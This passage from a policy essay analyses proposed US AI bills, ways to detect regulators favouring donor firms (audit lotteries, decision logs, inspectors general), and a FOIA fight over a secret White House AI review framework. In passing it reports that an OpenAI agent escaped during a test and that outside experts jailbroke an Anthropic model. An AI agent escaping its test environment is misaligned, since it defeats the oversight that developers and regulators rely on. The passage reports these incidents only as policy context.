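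The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties of the same kind. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California and New York laws and one in Illinois as the targets. State attorneys general could enforce the federal duties instead, which would make leniency from Washington worth less to developers. But they could not sue over a violation while the US attorney general was suing over it, so a friendly administration could protect a developer by starting a case and pursuing it slowly.

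The AI Kill Switch Act gives officials more discretion. One of its covered incidents is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. A broad reading could include any successful jailbreak, which would leave every developer exposed. A narrow reading might exclude both cases that Lieu's office gives as reasons for the bill. OpenAI's agent escaped during a test, and the definition excludes "structured testing". In Anthropic's case, outside experts reported a way past the safeguards, which is different from a system pursuing its own goal. The homeland security secretary could choose whichever reading suited the company involved.

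An order under this bill would have no end date. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and if the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be denied. The company could challenge the order in a federal appeals court, but the secretary would not have had to explain the refusal.

Neither bill is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 9917 (119th) Congressional Activities* lists the AI Kill Switch Act as being with the Homeland Security Committee. The Senate's risk evaluation bill went to the Commerce Committee in September 2025, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the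 summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Congress had no consensus and the president still opposed regulation.

That September the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said the FRONTIER Act would not advance (Faisal, 2026, *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*). Obernolte and Trahan have since released a revised outline, which adds corrective orders for developers that leave serious risks unaddressed. If the test of acceptable risk stays as it was, these orders would let an official enforce the vaguest part of the July text. Three other House members published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November.

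Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats are due to control both chambers by then, and Faisal expects committee leaders to favour stronger oversight. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

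## Disclosure, review and independent checks

Even if a statute forbids officials to reward donors, someone has to detect violations. Outsiders can do this only by comparing how officials treated similar firms. For that, they need the officials' criteria, each decision and the reasons for it, the cases officials chose not to pursue, and a record of contacts between officials and firms.

Many regulators publish their penalties and little else. Suppose that two regulators have each fined six firms for serious safety breaches:

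| | Firms in breach | Fined | Spared | Share fined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator A: donors to the governing party | 30 | 3 | 27 | 10 percent |
| Regulator A: other firms | 4 | 3 | 1 | 75 percent |
| Regulator B: donors to the governing party | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50 percent |
| Regulator B: other firms | 10 | 5 | 5 | 50 percent |

Counting the firms that were spared as well as those that were fined shows that A hardly ever fined a donor, while B treated donors and non-donors alike. The fines alone give the opposite impression, that A was impartial and B vindictive, because five of B's six fines went to firms that gave the party nothing.

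Such a table can include firms that were spared only if somebody recorded their breaches. Fisman and Wang's results from China suggest that connections can stop officials from inspecting a firm at all, and a firm that nobody inspects has no breaches on file. The record therefore has to start when a complaint or incident report arrives, before an official decides whether to investigate.

Contacts between companies and officials can explain how a decision came about. The news organisation ProPublica obtained 3,000 pages of emails from the Environmental Protection Agency showing how easily coal and chemical executives had won exemptions from air quality rules. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, the White House approved the exemptions without consulting the agency's scientists. This is good evidence that officials skipped the technical review, but it would show favouritism only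 if they had refused exemptions to similar plants.

### Trials of outside checks

Gujarat requires many polluting factories to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high emissions could lose a customer. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan changed this for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. They assigned the auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had engineers remeasure a sample of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy.

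Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true figure was 59 percent. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories they audited then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. The auditors could not punish anyone, so the factories presumably expected the regulator to act on the more accurate readings. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so nobody can say how much the lottery would have achieved without the remeasurement or the higher pay.

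Complaints from the public can also pressure a regulator. China makes its largest polluters publish continuous emissions readings. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024) had volunteers watch the readings of about 25,000 firms. When a firm broke a limit, the volunteers complained publicly on the social media site Weibo, complained privately or did nothing, depending on random assignment. Public complaints to the regulator reduced later violations by 62 percent, while private ones had a much smaller effect. Regulators also made more effort when the researchers added likes and shares to a post.

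Buntaine and colleagues found no sign that officials neglected other polluters to deal with the publicized cases. Publicity therefore seems to make a violation harder to ignore even in a country without competitive elections. However, the volunteers could see violations in hourly public data, and AI watchdogs have no comparable data on whether developers are following their safety frameworks.

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) compared municipalities audited before with those facing their first audit. A past audit reduced later corruption by 8 percent and made later legal action about 20 percent more likely. They attribute most of the reduction to politicians' fear of legal and other consequences outside elections. This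 suggests that disclosure achieves less where nobody can prosecute, sue or overrule the official.

### What AI oversight could borrow

The Gujarat design would suit AI evaluation quite well. Developers would pay into a fund in proportion to revenue, and the fund would pay an evaluator drawn by lot. This would remove a weakness of the FRONTIER Act, under which developers would hire their own verifiers. With 20 new models a year and six qualified laboratories, two laboratories could test every model independently if each laboratory did about seven evaluations a year. But few laboratories can test for both cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a lottery between two candidates gives little protection if the developer is on good terms with both.

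The regulator could disclose its own decisions in a published log. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes that every review of a model end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length, or a restriction under a named legal power. Officials would explain each outcome in writing, citing published standards. She also asks for annual statistics on the models reviewed and prompt public notice of any restriction.

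Those last two requests would not be enough to detect favouritism. Annual totals do not let anyone compare firms, and a notice of restriction covers only the firms that officials acted against. The log should also list the models that passed without conditions and the known weaknesses that officials decided to tolerate in them.

Some reasons will have to stay secret at first. Officials could still write them down before acting, give them at once to a reviewer with security clearance, and publish them once the developer has repaired the flaw. The document's date matters. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, one judge held it against officials that they wrote their justification after announcing the punishment.

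An agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, could read the classified files and compare the treatment of rival developers. De Mooy would require reviewers who missed a reporting deadline to notify an inspector general or Congress, and would return the whole question to Congress if they kept missing deadlines. But President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, so the post offers limited protection against a president. A board with members from both parties and staggered terms would be harder to replace all at once, though the courts may not let Congress protect board members from dismissal.

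Expedited court review would help a developer that officials had acted against. A judge could examine secret evidence in private and rule within days, which matters when the developer's product is off the market. Courts are much less useful when officials are lenient with a developer, as *Heckler v. Chaney* shows, so a rival or an injured customer would need a statutory right to complain and receive a reasoned answer.

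The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict AI models. Restrictions would be subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override, whichever law officials used to impose them. Applying these checks under any law is the best part of the proposal, because it would cover export law and any other existing power that officials might use to avoid a new statute.

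The congressional override is the weakest part. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been unable to cancel an executive decision without passing a measure that the president can veto, so an override would normally need two thirds of both chambers. Congress could avoid this by making restrictions lapse unless it voted to extend them, but a slow legislature might then let a justified restriction lapse. Members of Congress also accept donations from developers, and each vote on a single company would give them a chance to trade their votes for donations.

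### The June 2026 letters under these rules

The Commerce Department's three letters to Anthropic show what such rules would have required in practice. The deadlines here are invented.

| | 12 June: access barred for all foreigners | 26 June: Mythos 5 returns for listed organisations | 30 June: controls end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators drawn by lot | Begin repeating the reported jailbreak on Fable 5 and on rival models | Report the results | Test Anthropic's new filter |
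| Decision log | Give the legal power, the type of danger and the contacts that led to the letter | Give the criteria for the list and the number of organisations refused | Give the filter's test result and Anthropic's three commitments |
| Classified reasons | File a dated memo before sending the letter | File a memo on why Fable 5 is still blocked | Set a date for releasing both memos |
| Inspector general or board | Receives the letter and memo within a day | Compares the list with donations and contacts | Checks that each commitment reduces the reported danger |
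| Court | Accepts a challenge from the next day | Has ruled, after a hearing by 19 June | Hears any dispute over the commitments |

The emergency is a weak argument against these rules, because Commerce could still have sent the first letter that Friday evening. The rules require only a memo beforehand, which could be a page long.

The test on rival models would probably have been more useful than everything else in the table, because it could have shown whether the jailbroken Fable 5 was any more dangerous than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A record of contacts would also have helped settle whether officials gave Anthropic any details before asking it to withdraw the model.

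The log would also need to include requests, such as the one that OpenAI limit the launch of GPT-5.6. If it covered only formal orders, officials could keep a demand out of it by phoning the company instead.

### The campaign to publish the White House framework

Officials have moved away from disclosure since June. Days after the president signed Executive Order 14409, the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* links the decision to growing concern that such models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Senator Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about the reports (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

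The executive order classifies the capability tests and the threshold for coverage, but does not classify the unpublished review framework. A White House official told Axios that even unclassified material need not be "broadcast" to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

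On 9 September, 28 organisations signed a letter asking the president to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology organised it. The signatories included the free-market R Street Institute and Americans for Prosperity as well as Public Citizen, Common Cause and the Consumer Federation of America. These groups disagree about how much the government should regulate, but each could object to officials deciding in private what the public may use.

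The signatories wanted the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public, though they accepted that officials might withhold parts for security or confidentiality. They argued that the framework gives officials power to deny or restrict public access to AI models, that secrecy puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to see the text while it writes its own rules.

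On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy (2026) instead used the Freedom of Information Act to request the framework's text within 20 business days, and on 1 September it sued four agencies. In a sworn statement filed by Protect Democracy (2026), one investor said that in more than 25 years he had never had to make decisions in an industry whose federal rules he could not read. The government soon released 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

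On 30 October, 12 weeks after the request, the government refused to release any part of the 30 records it had found in a narrower search. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that accompanied the refusal:

| Records withheld | Pages | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberation |
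| A draft executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Presidential communications, internal deliberation, legal advice |
| 28 emails and letters telling developers which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, confidential business information |

The case for secrecy is strongest for the emails. A list of organisations with early access to a model that can break into networks would help anyone who wanted to steal the model. The government also says it derived the names from confidential customer lists it received for national security purposes. Neither reason applies to the criteria for choosing partners, which officials could publish without naming anyone.

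The case for withholding the framework itself is weaker. The national security exemption applies only to information that the government has properly classified, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August unless somebody classified the text later. Some passages may well describe how the government protects a model in its possession, but at least some of the seven pages could probably be released safely. De Mooy points out that the government has for decades published the thresholds in its export rules, such as encryption strength, while keeping its assessment methods secret.

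Protect Democracy had also asked for records of the framework's legal authority. The government pointed to the draft of the executive order. This may reflect a narrow search, but officials with a convincing legal basis could have stated it in a paragraph.

The secrecy may have an innocent explanation. A Semafor column compares the situation to the early days of aviation and suggests that officials do not yet have a settled method to hide. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

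The dispute also shows that freedom of information law can do little about a fast decision. Commerce imposed and lifted its controls on Fable 5 in 18 days. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that a simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average in 2025. A log that officials must publish without being asked would avoid this delay.

### Where these checks fall short

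Developers can game a published test, so a regulator would have to keep its current questions secret. It could release old questions after replacing them, which would let outsiders check past decisions, though not the latest ones. A developer that challenged a failing result would have to rely on a judge or board with access to the secret questions.

Some cyber findings are dangerous even in summary. For example, attackers could learn where to look from a log entry that mentions a flaw in hospital software. Delaying publication works if somebody can repair the flaw in the meantime. It works less well for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies, and some reasons for restricting such a model might never be safe to publish.

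Statistics will not settle many disputes about favouritism. Suppose officials review 30 models in a year, half of them from developers that the government likes. They restrict one model from the favoured developers and five from the others. Even if officials ignored politics, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about one time in 12. In practice the evidence would be weaker still, because several models would come from the same company and share its safety practices. An inspector will probably learn more by comparing the files of two similar cases than by analysing a year of data.

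Disclosure can also harm firms. If the log lists every complaint, a developer may lose customers over an accusation that officials rightly dismissed. Delaying publication of dismissed complaints by a year would limit the damage. The log might also help a hostile official find grounds to reopen old cases.

Review boards are vulnerable to regulatory capture. Most people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, hope to work for one or own shares in one. Excluding them would leave a board without the expertise to check what developers and officials tell it. A legislature could instead require members to sell their shares, ban them from industry jobs for two years after they leave, and draw the panel for each case by lot. Those rules would do little about members who owe their seats to the president, and a board chosen for its loyalty could make a biased decision look independently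 approved.

Publicity might even encourage favour-seeking. If the log showed that donors' models passed quickly and critics' models did not, voters and judges might object, but other developers might start donating. Many of these favours are lawful and already public, so exposing them brings the donor no penalty. Like Brazil's audits, a published log would need to be backed by a legal threat, such as the power of a court or board to cancel biased decisions.
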